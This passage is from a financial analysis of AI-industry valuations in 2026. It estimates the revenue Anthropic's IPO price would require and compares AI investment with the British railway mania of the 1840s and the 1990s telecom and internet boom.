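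Anthropic's coverage could fall towards OpenAI's level next year. In the second quarter of 2026, it had about 57 cents of each dollar of revenue left for computing after its other costs. At that rate and the third quarter's pace of sales, a full year would leave about $39bn, or 55% of the $69.8bn of commitments due by September 2027. The rest would have to come from investors, including Google, Amazon and Broadcom, which are also suppliers it owes.

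## How much future revenue the valuations assume

Anthropic's customers roughly cover its costs, but the cash left over is very small compared with its valuation. At the close of its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion, or 255 years of free cash flow at the pace of the first half of 2026. Buyers were paying for cash they expected Anthropic to make in the 2030s.

Paying for future revenue isn't a mistake in itself. A half-built block of flats has no tenants but still sells for a lot of money because buyers can estimate the rent. They have overpaid only if no sensible estimate based on what people knew at the time could support the price.

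### What future cash is worth today

If investors can earn 10% a year on other shares of similar risk, then $110 a year from now is worth $100 to them today, and so is $121 in two years. The 10% is their *required return*. The present value of a company is all its future free cash flow, discounted in this way and added up:

**value = free cash flow in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + free cash flow in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …**

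Here r is the required return. If free cash flow grows at the same rate g every year for ever, each term is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the endless sum simplifies to:

**value = next year's free cash flow ÷ (r − g)**

This formula works only if the required return, r, is larger than the growth rate, g. Tarn, the invented company, had free cash flow of −$65m. Suppose investors expect $30m next year and growth of 5% a year after that. With a required return of 10%, Tarn is worth $30m ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $600m, which equals its valuation. If they expect growth of 4% instead, it is worth $500m, and at 6% it is worth $750m. A small change in expected long-term growth therefore changes the price a lot, even if expectations for next year stay the same.

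### Working backwards from Anthropic's price

Nobody knows Anthropic's long-run growth rate, so it is easier to start from the price and ask what would justify it.

1. Investors who want 10% a year need their $1.76 trillion to become about $4.56 trillion in ten years, if Anthropic pays them nothing before then and issues no new shares.
2. If the company is then worth 20 times its yearly free cash flow, it needs free cash flow of about $228bn.
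3. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as free cash flow, it needs about $910bn of revenue.
4. That is some 13 times its run rate in late 2026.

The steady-growth formula gives a value of 20 times free cash flow when the required return is 10% and cash flow grows 5% a year forever, roughly the growth rate of the American economy before adjusting for inflation. The table changes one assumption at a time, then all three together.

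| Assumptions | Free cash flow needed, $bn a year | Revenue needed, $bn a year | Multiple of the run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% return, 20 times free cash flow, 25% margin | 228 | 913 | 13 |
| 8% return | 190 | 760 | 11 |
| 12% return | 273 | 1,093 | 16 |
| 30 times free cash flow | 152 | 609 | 9 |
| 15 times free cash flow | 304 | 1,217 | 18 |
| 35% margin | 228 | 652 | 10 |
| 15% margin | 228 | 1,522 | 22 |
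| 8% return, 30 times, 35% margin | 127 | 362 | 5 |
| 12% return, 15 times, 15% margin | 364 | 2,429 | 36 |

The first row requires growth of about 30% a year for a decade. Amazon, perhaps the best precedent, grew about 24% a year from a similar starting point, from $61bn in revenue in 2012 to $514bn in 2022. Anthropic would have to grow faster than that over the decade, but it also starts with a much higher growth rate. If it tripled its revenue in the first year, it would need only 18% a year for the other nine.

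The assumed free cash flow margin of 25% looks harder to defend. Anthropic's margin was 21% in the first half of 2026, but it would have been about 7% if the company had paid its staff entirely in cash. Because Anthropic pays staff partly in shares, the assumption of no new shares is also generous. If the share count grew by 2% a year, the free cash flow needed would rise from $228bn to $278bn.

Other adjustments would make the price easier to justify. Buyers also got a claim on Anthropic's cash, and deducting $150bn for it would lower every figure by about 9%, though the company's computing bills may well use up that cash. Using the smaller share count behind Bhuiyan's $1.3 trillion valuation would cut the free cash flow needed to $169bn, but the larger count is the right one because people who hold options or convertible notes will want their part of that cash flow too.

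ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put Nvidia's market value at $3.6 trillion on the day Anthropic listed. Nvidia earned $65.3bn in its latest quarter, or $261bn a year at that pace. Its profit is a fair stand-in for free cash flow, because other companies own the factories that make its chips. Under the first row's assumptions, Nvidia would need $467bn of free cash flow a year in ten years, 1.8 times what it earns now, while Anthropic would need 33 times its annualized free cash flow from the first half of 2026.

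If Nvidia paid out all its profit, growth of less than 3% a year would justify its price under the steady-growth formula. Nvidia's profits come from companies that are building data centres in the hope of future AI revenue, and investors paying only 14 times earnings probably doubt that those profits will last. Given Nvidia's multiple, 20 times free cash flow is probably not a cautious guess for Anthropic in 2036.

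These figures are averages over possible futures. If investors think Anthropic's shares have a 50% chance of becoming worthless, the company would need about $456bn a year in revenue in the good outcome to justify the same price.

### Bain's $6 trillion

Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, describes a similar calculation by the consulting firm Bain for the whole industry. Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and assumes that this spending equals about 25% of the industry's revenue, so revenue has to approach $6 trillion. Bain thinks existing uses could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of that, mostly from businesses, which leaves a gap of at least $4.2 trillion.

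Bain lists some ways to fill the gap: $900bn from robots and industrial simulation, $400bn from self-driving vehicles and other automation, and $100bn to $200bn or more from chatbots that carry advertising and replace web search. These add up to about $1.5 trillion, and the other $2.7 trillion would have to come from products that don't exist yet. Bain's examples include drug discovery and mental health support. David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, says that paying for the infrastructure would mean adding about 1% to the world's yearly economic growth. This fits the total, since 1% of roughly $120 trillion of world output, added every year for five years, is about $6 trillion.

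Bain's estimate depends mostly on the 25% ratio, which it took from cloud providers' past spending. A rough check is to calculate what the owners of the data centres need to earn. If they spend $1.5 trillion every year, the equipment lasts six years and investors want a 10% return, they need about $2.1 trillion a year after running costs. If running costs, including staff and research, take half of revenue, the industry needs $4.1 trillion in revenue. If they take a third, it needs $3.1 trillion. Bain's $6 trillion is right only if running costs take nearly two-thirds. The gap is therefore probably smaller than Bain's headline figure, but even $3.1 trillion is well above Bain's highest estimate for existing uses.

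The $1.5 trillion is less controversial. In Goldman Sachs's baseline, yearly AI investment rises from $765bn in 2026 to $1.6 trillion. But the bank derives that path from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and says it does not try to forecast demand from AI's users. The two estimates agree about how much companies plan to build, but this is not evidence that customers will pay for it. If revenue disappoints, companies will cancel orders and build less, which will close the gap.

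Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) put the revenue needed by 2030 at $2 trillion and the shortfall at $800bn, which implies that $1.2 trillion would be available. A year later, Bain's estimate of the revenue needed had tripled, but its low estimate of available revenue was still $1.2 trillion.

Even that $1.2 trillion depends on businesses finding large savings. Insurance Journal (2026) reports a Bain survey, completed in April, of executives at 951 companies with more than $100m in revenue. Of the companies that measured their savings from AI, 40% had cut costs by 10% or less, and most had expected more. Some 44% of companies were counting on savings they had not yet made as a main source of money for their next round of AI spending.

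### HSBC's gap for OpenAI

In November 2025 the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need another $207bn of funding by 2030 (Lichtenberg 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). HSBC expected OpenAI's users to grow from 10% of the world's adults to 44%, about 3 billion people, with one in ten paying. It also expected AI companies to win a small part of the digital advertising market. OpenAI's revenue would pass $213bn in 2030, but its computing would cost $792bn between late 2025 and 2030. Doubling the share of users who pay would bring in another $194bn, almost as much as the $207bn OpenAI would need.

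HSBC's cost figure was the first part of its forecast to become outdated, because it assumed that OpenAI would use and pay for all the capacity it had announced. OpenAI's later target of about $600bn is $192bn below HSBC's figure, which nearly removes the shortfall by itself. OpenAI has also raised $133bn since the forecast, although some of that money is conditional and HSBC had already counted part of Nvidia's contribution.

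The revenue forecast now looks like the bigger problem. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November 2026, unchanged since September and nearly 20% below its own forecast, according to *La bulle de l'IA a-t-elle éclaté ?*, from the French site Developpez. *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already cut its revenue expectations for the year by $20bn. OpenAI must more than quadruple its revenue to reach HSBC's figure for 2030.

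ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030* points out that HSBC also left Google out of its estimate of the consumer market. HSBC valued that market at $129bn in 2030 and expected OpenAI's share to fall from 71% to 56%. If Google took a quarter of the market and everyone else shrank in proportion, OpenAI would lose about $18bn of revenue that year.

### If AI does a quarter of the work

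Optimists start from wages instead of software budgets. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could do up to a quarter of current work in the United States and Europe, and that wide adoption could raise the world's yearly output by 7% over ten years. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all jobs, put the world's total pay at around $60 trillion a year in 2025. If AI did a quarter of the work worldwide, including in poorer countries that the forecast didn't cover, it would replace about $15 trillion of wages a year.

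The numbers above look modest next to $15 trillion in replaced wages. Anthropic's $910bn would be 6 cents per dollar of those wages, and Bain's $6 trillion would be 40 cents.

The weak assumption is that AI companies could charge close to the wages they replace, even though rivals' models do the same job. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations as profit between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. On $15 trillion, 2.2% is $330bn a year for all AI labs, cloud companies and chipmakers combined, while Anthropic's valuation requires about $228bn for Anthropic alone.

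Wages replaced are only a rough measure of AI's value, and there are some very profitable exceptions to Nordhaus's average. AI may also create products that no worker could have made. Bain's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) attributes three-quarters of the opportunity and disruption to innovation and shifts between competitors rather than to productivity gains. But the profits at stake include profits that would move from one company to another, and the company that gains them may not be the one that sold the AI.

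### Why uncertainty can raise a fair price

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that not knowing how fast a young company will grow makes its shares worth more, even to careful investors. This follows from the steady-growth formula. Tarn, the earlier example, has $30m of free cash flow next year and a required return of 10%.

| What investors believe about growth | Value if growth is low, $m | Value if growth is high, $m | Fair price today, $m |
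|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for certain | – | – | 600 |
| 3% or 7%, equally likely | 429 | 1,000 | 714 |
| 1% or 9%, equally likely | 333 | 3,000 | 1,667 |

Expected growth is 5% in every row, but high growth adds more to the value than low growth takes away. If investors in the last row then learn that growth will be 1%, the price falls by 80%, even though they made no mistake.

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty about future profits would explain Nasdaq share prices at their March 2000 peak. They judged the amount high but plausible, partly because it would also explain the shares' large daily swings. Their earlier *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2003) found that a company's valuation relative to the recorded value of its assets tends to fall as the company ages, as their theory predicts if investors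 gradually learn how much it can earn.

The argument is much weaker when fast growth has to end. If Anthropic's revenue had an equal chance of growing by 20% or 40% a year for ten years, its expected revenue in the tenth year would be 27% higher than with certain growth of 30%. That boost is useful but far smaller than the one in the last row of the table. Growth of 40% would also take Anthropic's revenue to almost $2 trillion. The more revenue grows in the good outcome, the more likely the company is to run out of customers, and a limit on that growth removes the advantage that the theory relies on.

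The required return may not stay at 10% either. Investors can spread the risk that one start-up fails by owning many others, but they can't do the same with a risk that affects most of the market. According to Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026), nine of the world's ten most valuable listed companies focus on AI. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models this problem. A new technology starts small, so investors barely worry about its risks. If it does well enough to spread through the economy, everyone's wealth comes to depend on it, investors demand a higher return, and prices fall even though the technology has succeeded. Investors can identify such a peak only in hindsight.

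Critics can fairly object that enough uncertainty will justify almost any price. Pástor and Veronesi check their theory against daily price swings, which helps, but speculation also makes prices swing. Some prices from 2000 don't fit any theory that assumes careful investors. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes how the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public that March and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders. Each 3Com share came with a right to about one and a half Palm shares, yet it sold for less than one Palm share, which valued the rest of 3Com at about minus $22bn. Uncertainty about Palm's future can't explain this, because buying 3Com was a cheaper way to own Palm.

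## What paid for the railway boom of the 1840s and the internet boom of the 1990s

British investors in the 1840s and American investors in the late 1990s also paid for a new technology's revenue years before it arrived. Railways and the internet both worked and attracted huge numbers of paying customers, but most people who bought railway shares in the summer of 1845 or telecommunications shares in early 2000 lost much of their money.

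### A tenth down and the rest on demand

A British railway company needed an act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and Parliament approved another 8,000 over the next three years. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9m, according to Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). That was 7.3% of Britain's gross domestic product (GDP) and half of all investment in the country. The same share of American GDP today would be about $2.2 trillion, almost three times the five large cloud companies' projected spending for 2026.

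Nearly all the money came from private individuals. Railway companies advertised for shareholders in newspapers and let them pay in instalments:

1. An investor applied for a share with a face value of, say, £50 and paid a deposit of 10%, or £5.
2. The promoters had to find subscribers for three-quarters of the company's capital before they could ask Parliament for permission to build.
3. If Parliament agreed, the company demanded the other £45 in stages as construction went on. Each demand was known as a *call*.
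4. If a shareholder missed a call by two months, the company could sue for the money or begin to confiscate the share.

The deposit magnified gains and losses. If investors decided that a £50 share would be worth £53.50 once fully paid, a rise of 7%, the £5 deposit became worth £8.50, a gain of 70%. If they decided it would be worth only £45, the deposit was worth nothing and the holder could still owe £45. Campbell (2010) calculates in *Bubbles and Leverage* that people who subscribed to new railways in 1845 made an average return of 107% on the first day of trading, after allowing for general movements in railway shares. On fully paid shares they would have made between 3% and 7%.

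At the end of 1845, the London Stock Exchange listed 186 new railway companies whose shares had a combined face value of £158.0m. Shareholders had paid in £15.6m and had promised the other £142m, which was more than a quarter of Britain's GDP that year. These promises resemble the AI labs' compute commitments, except that private shareholders made them, not companies.

Most of the calls for further payment on railway shares came between 1846 and 1848, when many shareholders had to sell some shares to pay for others. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that shares did 9.7% worse than the railway index in the week of a call. The gap narrowed to 4.7% over five weeks, so part of the drop came from people selling in a hurry.

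*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) found that merchants pledged 31% of the capital on two lists of railway subscribers that Parliament printed, while women and clergymen together pledged 1.2%. The richest 1% of subscribers pledged almost a third. This suggests that writers at the time were wrong to blame naive investors, such as widows and clergymen. But the larger list left out anyone who had pledged less than £2,000, about ten years' income for Charlotte Brontë's family, so small investors are missing from much of the data. The lists also don't show who bought shares from the first subscribers.

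### Real traffic, poor profits

Passengers and freight customers paid the railways £4.5m in 1843 and £12.7m in 1850, but Odlyzko's figures show that track grew faster than receipts.

| Year | Miles open | Receipts, £m | Receipts per mile, £ | Railway investment, £m | Investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | 4.5 | 2,202 | 4.8 | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 | 13.1 | 2.4% |
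| 1847 | 3,945 | 8.4 | 2,129 | 43.9 | 7.3% |
| 1849 | 6,032 | 11.4 | 1,890 | 24.8 | 4.2% |
| 1851 | 6,890 | 14.4 | 2,090 | 9.9 | 1.8% |
| 1856 | 8,707 | 22.0 | 2,527 | 9.0 | 1.2% |

Receipts per mile didn't pass their 1845 level until 1856. The railways' own earnings paid for very little of the construction. Between 1846 and 1848 the companies invested £107m and collected £25.7m from customers, about half of which went on running costs. The rest would have covered about 12% of the construction, but the companies paid much of it out as dividends.

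Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, tracked the railways already open when the boom began. As a share of the money shareholders had paid in, their dividends rose from 4.4% at the start of 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Their share prices peaked in August 1845, nearly two years before the dividends. Investors who bought at the start of 1843 and held until the end of 1850 made about 7% in total, including dividends, while investors in large companies outside the industry made 57%. People who bought at the peak did far worse, as an index of all railway shares fell by 66% from August 1845 to April 1850.

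Odlyzko traces the losses to mistaken forecasts. Construction cost about 50% more than promoters had projected, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%. For example, a company that planned to spend £100 on a line needed £11.67 of revenue, £4.67 of it for running costs, to make the 7% profit typical of official forecasts. If revenue was 35% lower, it collected £7.58 and kept £3.79 after running costs. Because the line had cost £150, the return was 2.5%. If only one of these errors had occurred, the return would have been between 4.5% and 6%.

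That estimate is close to what happened. Captain Douglas Galton's *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*, which covers 1858 but includes figures for earlier years, gives a return of 2.83% on all the capital in the industry in 1849. Lenders had supplied 22% of that capital and received interest of 4.67%. Holders of preference shares, which paid a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders got anything, had supplied 9% and received 5.63%. These two groups took more than half of what remained after running costs. Ordinary shareholders were left with 1.88%, less than the 3% or so they could have earned on government bonds.

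Charlotte Brontë was one of the ordinary shareholders. She wrote in 1849 that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway had cost £50 when first issued, had risen to £120 and were down to £20. The chairman, George Hudson, had manipulated the company's accounts, and many shareholders blamed him for their losses. But the company's new lines would have disappointed them even under an honest chairman. An inquiry found that the lines Parliament had approved before the boom were returning 7.0%, those approved in 1845 0.6%, and those approved in 1846 less than 0.1%.

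The established companies had a reason to build poor lines, because a rival might otherwise build them and take their passengers. Campbell and Turner's *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (2015) reports that 72% of railway routes had no competing line in 1843. By 1850, only 32% of the established companies' routes had none. The paper compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if nobody expanded, but each does better by expanding if the others do. It also finds that companies with larger networks earned higher returns in 1850. Building may therefore have been the right choice for each company, even though together they ruined their shareholders. Executives at the large cloud companies face a similar choice now, since a company that stops building may lose customers to one that continues.

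The boom also contributed to a financial crisis in 1847. Harvests had failed, and payments for imported food drained the Bank of England's gold. The Bank raised the cost of borrowing just as railway companies were demanding tens of millions of pounds from shareholders (New York Fed, *Crisis Chronicles*, 2015). The panic ended when the government told the Bank it could exceed the legal limit on issuing notes. Railway building slowed only a little. Companies spent £24.8m in 1849, when their share prices were close to their lowest point, because a small return on a finished line was better than nothing.

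### Whether investors should have known

Odlyzko calls the railway boom a "collective hallucination" and argues that by mid-1846 investors had enough public information to know that they would be disappointed. They hoped for an annual profit of 10% on their capital. The industry had raised about £230m by the end of 1849, so it would have needed £23m of profit. With running costs at half of revenue, that meant £46m of revenue, almost 8% of Britain's GDP and four times what customers paid that year. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published the main argument against the railways' prospects in a widely read survey in October 1846, but investors ignored it.

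Campbell (2012) disagrees that investors were irrational. He compared railways with other companies in each of 417 weeks. Railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks based on current dividends alone, in none once he allowed for actual dividend growth over the following two years, and in 41 when he extended this to six years. He concludes that investors priced railways sensibly for the near future but couldn't see further ahead, partly because nobody could have predicted the potato blight and the slump that followed.

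A railway lasts for decades, so a share price that is right about only two years of dividends is still a bad price. The two accounts agree on this more than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about what people could have known. Odlyzko admits that his evidence is weaker for mid-1845, when share prices were at their highest and Parliament had not yet approved most of the new lines. By the end of November 1845, the established companies' shares had lost 18%. His case is much stronger against the investors who kept paying for construction in 1846 and 1847.

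Neither account gives much support to Pástor and Veronesi's theory that share prices fall when a new technology spreads through the whole economy. If the theory applied to the railways, share prices should have been most volatile around April 1850, when they were lowest, but Campbell found that they were most volatile in 1845 and 1848. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, also found little evidence for the theory.

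Investors in the 1840s had one good reason to ignore the sceptics, which was the outcome of Britain's smaller railway boom in the 1830s. That boom was still equivalent to about $2 trillion in the American economy of 2010. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes it as both wildly speculative and profitable. Share prices collapsed, but the lines opened a few years later and made good money. When prices fell in the late 1840s, many shareholders thought the same thing was happening again and kept their shares.

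The boom left Britain with a national railway network. By the end of 1858, companies had opened about half of the mileage that Parliament approved in 1846, and the industry's receipts were double their 1849 level. The Economist wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but that "commercially, they are great failures". Dividends never returned to their pre-crash peak. *How Good Was the Profitability of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009) found that, from the mid-1870s onwards, returns were generally below what investors required.

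### Companies that lived on share sales

The internet boom ran from about 1995 to March 2000. The Nasdaq index, which contained most of the new technology companies, peaked at 5,048 on 10 March 2000 and fell by 78% over the next two and a half years.

Many internet companies spent far more than their customers paid them and covered the difference by selling shares. Webvan, an online grocer, raised $375m in its IPO in November 1999. In 2000 it lost $453m on sales of $178m. Each delivery cost too much, and the company closed in July 2001 because it could not raise more money.

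In March 2000 the magazine Barron's published a Pegasus Research study of 207 internet companies. It found that 74% were using up cash and that 51 would run out within a year. How long a company's cash would last was a better guide to its survival than its share price. Amazon lost $1.4bn in 2000 and its shares fell by more than 90%, but it had sold €690m of convertible bonds in February 2000, a month before the market peaked, and had enough cash to keep going until it made a profit.

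The start-ups' spending also made other companies look healthier. The start-ups bought advertising from AOL, then the largest internet provider in the United States, and computers and network equipment from established suppliers. When investors stopped funding the start-ups, those sales disappeared. An AI lab with many start-ups as customers is vulnerable to the same loss.

### AOL buys Time Warner

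On 10 January 2000 AOL agreed to pay about $165bn in its own shares for Time Warner, which owned film studios, magazines and cable television networks. AOL's shareholders received 55% of the combined company, although AOL brought in less than a fifth of the revenue.

AOL's purchase of Time Warner closed in January 2001 with the shares at about $47, and by July 2002 they had fallen below $10. The combined company reported a loss of $98.7bn for 2002, the largest in American corporate history at the time. Almost all of the loss was a non-cash write-down, because the businesses were worth less than the share price had implied in 2000.

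The original Time Warner shareholders lost the most from the merger, because they had swapped a claim on films and cable subscriptions for shares in an overpriced internet company. AOL's owners also lost heavily, but much less than they would have without the deal. At the end of 2002 the combined company was worth around $58bn, so the 55% held by AOL's owners was worth about $32bn, mostly because of Time Warner's old businesses. When Time Warner spun off AOL in 2009, the market valued it at about $2.5bn.

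### Lending to customers

Lucent and Nortel made equipment for telephone and data networks. After new laws opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, dozens of young carriers wanted equipment but had little money to buy it, so the manufacturers lent them the money.

By September 2000 Lucent had promised about $8.1bn in loans and guarantees to customers, equal to 28% of its yearly revenue excluding businesses it later spun off. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2bn to one customer, Winstar, which sold wireless connections to offices. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and a court later found that Lucent had pushed it to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it so that Lucent could report higher sales. The court ordered Lucent to return a $188m repayment it had collected shortly before the bankruptcy.

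Lucent set aside about $3.5bn over its next two financial years for customers' unpaid bills and loans. Lost sales hurt it far more, as revenue fell from $28.9bn in 2000 to $12.3bn in 2002. Its shares, which had valued the company at $258bn in December 1999, fell below $1. The SEC later charged Lucent with improperly booking more than $1.1bn of revenue in 2000, but the charge concerned when Lucent recorded sales, not its loans to customers.

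Nortel had promised to lend its customers about $3.1bn, of which they had borrowed about $1.4bn by the end of 2000. Even if customers had repaid none of the $1.4bn, that would have made up only about 5% of the $27.3bn Nortel lost in 2001. Much of the rest came from writing down companies it had bought with its own expensive shares. Nortel cut roughly two-thirds of its staff, and it went bankrupt in 2009.

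Supplier finance worsened the slump at both companies but didn't cause it. It made their sales look stronger than they were in 1999 and 2000, which encouraged them to expand, and then added loan losses when sales collapsed.

### Swapping capacity

Global Crossing built undersea and long-distance fibre-optic cables, and Qwest built a network across the United States. Both sold other carriers the right to use part of their capacity, typically for about 20 years. By 2000 there was too much capacity and few buyers, so carriers increasingly sold it to each other.

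Suppose two carriers each pay the other $100m on the same day for 20 years' use of a cable. Neither has more money than before. But if each books its sale immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each reports $100m of revenue, $5m of expense and a $95m profit in the first year. Operating cash flow and capital expenditure both rise by $100m, so free cash flow doesn't change.

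Some capacity swaps made sense, because a carrier with a spare cable under the Atlantic might need one across Asia. Critics usually objected that companies made many of the deals just before the end of a quarter, for capacity they had little use for. In 2002 the SEC's accountants told carriers that most such exchanges should produce no revenue, and Qwest announced that it would reverse about $950m in revenue.

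Qwest faced heavier penalties than Global Crossing. The SEC accused Qwest of fraudulently booking $3.8bn of revenue between 1999 and 2002, partly from swaps, and the company paid a $250m penalty. A jury convicted its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, of selling shares while he knew that the company would struggle to meet its targets, and he was sentenced to about six years in prison. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4bn of debt. The SEC's case focused on the company's failure to tell investors how much of its reported growth came from swaps, and three former executives paid $100,000 each without admitting wrongdoing.

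WorldCom, another large carrier, used the cruder trick of recording the fees it paid to use other companies' lines as capital expenditure instead of running costs. This raised its reported profit and operating cash flow by billions of dollars but did not change its free cash flow. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 owing about $41bn.

### Fibre for traffic that didn't come

WorldCom's executives also helped spread the idea that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year and roughly 300,000-fold in five years. Traffic had grown at roughly that rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996. By 1998 Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, both of AT&T's laboratories, had estimated that it was doubling about once a year, or growing 32-fold in five years. Carriers that believed the higher figure laid fibre for demand thousands of times larger than what arrived.

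Engineers had meanwhile learned to send many colours of light down one strand of fibre, so every existing cable could carry far more data. Less than 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use, according to estimates from 2001 and 2002. Prices collapsed, and carriers with large debts couldn't pay the interest.

According to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations*, American long-distance fibre networks cost about $100bn. European mobile companies spent about €100bn on licences for faster mobile networks. He calls these the two biggest real investment disasters of the period, as opposed to falls in share prices. He estimates that the railway boom was more than ten times larger relative to the economy. In July 2002 the head of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, told the Senate that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of market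 value.

The cables remained useful. Global Crossing had reported $22.4bn of assets at the time of its bankruptcy. An investor from Singapore then bought 61.5% of it for $250m, which valued the whole company at about $400m. At that price, its network could make money from customers who would never have paid enough to cover the original cost. Cheap fibre later carried online video and cloud computing, but the people who had paid for the cables got little of the benefit.

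### Cisco's profits and its share price

Cisco made the equipment that directs internet traffic. It sold to established companies as well as start-ups, had almost no debt and was very profitable. On 27 March 2000 its shares closed at $80.06, giving it a market value of about $555bn, and it was briefly the most valuable company in the world.

| Cisco | Year to July 2000 | Year to July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
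| Revenue, $bn | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Net income, $bn | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Operating cash flow, $bn | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Share price | $80.06 at the peak, March 2000 | $8.60 at the low, October 2002 |

Cisco's share price fell by 89%, although its revenue was the same and its operating cash flow was higher. In between, it lost $1.0bn in one year after writing off $2.2bn of equipment and parts it couldn't use, but it was never in financial danger. Investors were paying more than 200 times its yearly profit at the peak and about 33 times at the low.

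Cisco's shares didn't close above their 2000 peak until 10 December 2025, more than 25 years later. By then its annual profit had grown to about $10bn, nearly four times as much as in 2000. That is growth of about 5.5% a year, which is respectable for a large company but far too low to justify the share price in 2000. Even in December 2025 the whole company was worth about $317bn, over 40% less than at its peak. The share price recovered because Cisco had spent heavily on buying back its own shares, which left fewer of them.

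Nvidia is today's obvious counterpart to Cisco, but its investors are taking a different risk. Cisco's shareholders lost money because they had paid too much for their shares, even though the company's profits lasted. Nvidia's shares trade at about 14 times profit, so they are in danger mainly if its customers cut back, as Lucent's and Cisco's customers did in 2001.

### The three booms compared

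The internet column is the least tidy because nobody published one set of accounts for the industry, so most of its figures come from individual companies.

| Measure | Railways, 1845–50 | Internet and telecoms, 1996–2002 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak investment as a share of GDP | 7.3% of Britain's | A little over 1% of America's, for telecoms | About 2.7% of America's, for the five large cloud companies, some of it spent abroad |
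| Share of investment paid from earnings | At most about 12% | Most of it at old telephone companies, almost none at new carriers and internet firms | Roughly all of it at the five large cloud companies combined; much less at OpenAI and the specialist cloud companies |
| Debt | Loans were 22% of capital by 1849 | WorldCom owed about $41bn and Global Crossing $12.4bn | Bond sales equal to almost two-fifths of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure, plus heavy borrowing elsewhere |
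| Supplier finance | Little, though large railways guaranteed smaller ones' dividends | Lucent's promises equalled 28% of a year's revenue | Nvidia's guarantees equal 40% of nine months' revenue, and its share purchases 20% |
| Revenue growth near the peak | Industry receipts up 22% in 1845 | Cisco up 55% in the year to July 2000 | Anthropic up about twelvefold in a year; OpenAI flat from September to November |
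| Price relative to earnings | About 32 times dividends | Cisco over 200 times profit; many internet firms had no profit | Nvidia about 14 times profit; Alphabet about 30 times without paper gains; Anthropic about 255 times free cash flow |
| Life of the assets | Decades | Fibre about 20 years or more, network equipment much less | Buildings for decades; chips, most of the cost, for three to six years |

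Funding is the biggest difference between the AI boom and the two earlier ones. Railway companies and young carriers stopped building when outsiders stopped funding them, except on lines they had nearly finished. Microsoft and its rivals could pay for a large part of today's construction without further borrowing. OpenAI and CoreWeave resemble Winstar much more closely, because both need outside money to meet their commitments. The AI industry in 2026 therefore includes both kinds of company, and an industry-wide average hides the weaker ones.

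Supplier finance is more worrying than it was in 2000 relative to sales, but much less worrying relative to profit. Lucent's promises to customers were nearly seven times its profit in 2000. Nvidia's guarantees are less than it now earns in two quarters, though it would probably have to pay them when its profit was falling.

Between 1843 and 1846, trains were busy and dividends were rising because the new railway lines hadn't opened yet. Passenger receipts on the ten largest lines rose by 41% in that period, with only 25% more track. The shortage of computing power in 2026 is likewise evidence of demand, but it can't show whether demand will be large enough once companies have finished what they are building. Believers in AI often point out that no chips are idle, while most of the internet boom's fibre lay unused, but the railways make this argument less reassuring.

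AI revenue is growing far faster than railway receipts or Cisco's sales did. If this continues for even two or three more years, the comparison with the 1840s will look mistaken. But AI prices may also fall faster than railway prices did, because a business can switch AI models in an afternoon, while there was often only one railway between two towns.

Both booms are famous partly because they ended in a crash. The railway boom of the 1830s looked just as reckless but ended well, so anyone who compares AI only with the booms of the 1840s and 1990s assumes from the start that it will end badly.

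The difference that counts most against AI is how soon its chips need replacing. Railway receipts per mile of track took eleven years to recover after 1845, and the rails were still there when the passengers came. Unused fibre could lie in the ground for a decade at little cost. Chips bought in 2026 will be worn out or obsolete by about 2032, even on the companies' own assumptions. If customers arrive late, the buildings and power connections will still be there, but someone will have to buy new chips.

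## How a fall in prices would start and spread

Comparisons with famous crashes leave out the booms that ended well. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) avoids this problem by counting every American industry whose shares soared at some point since 1928, whether or not they later crashed.

### How often booms end in crashes

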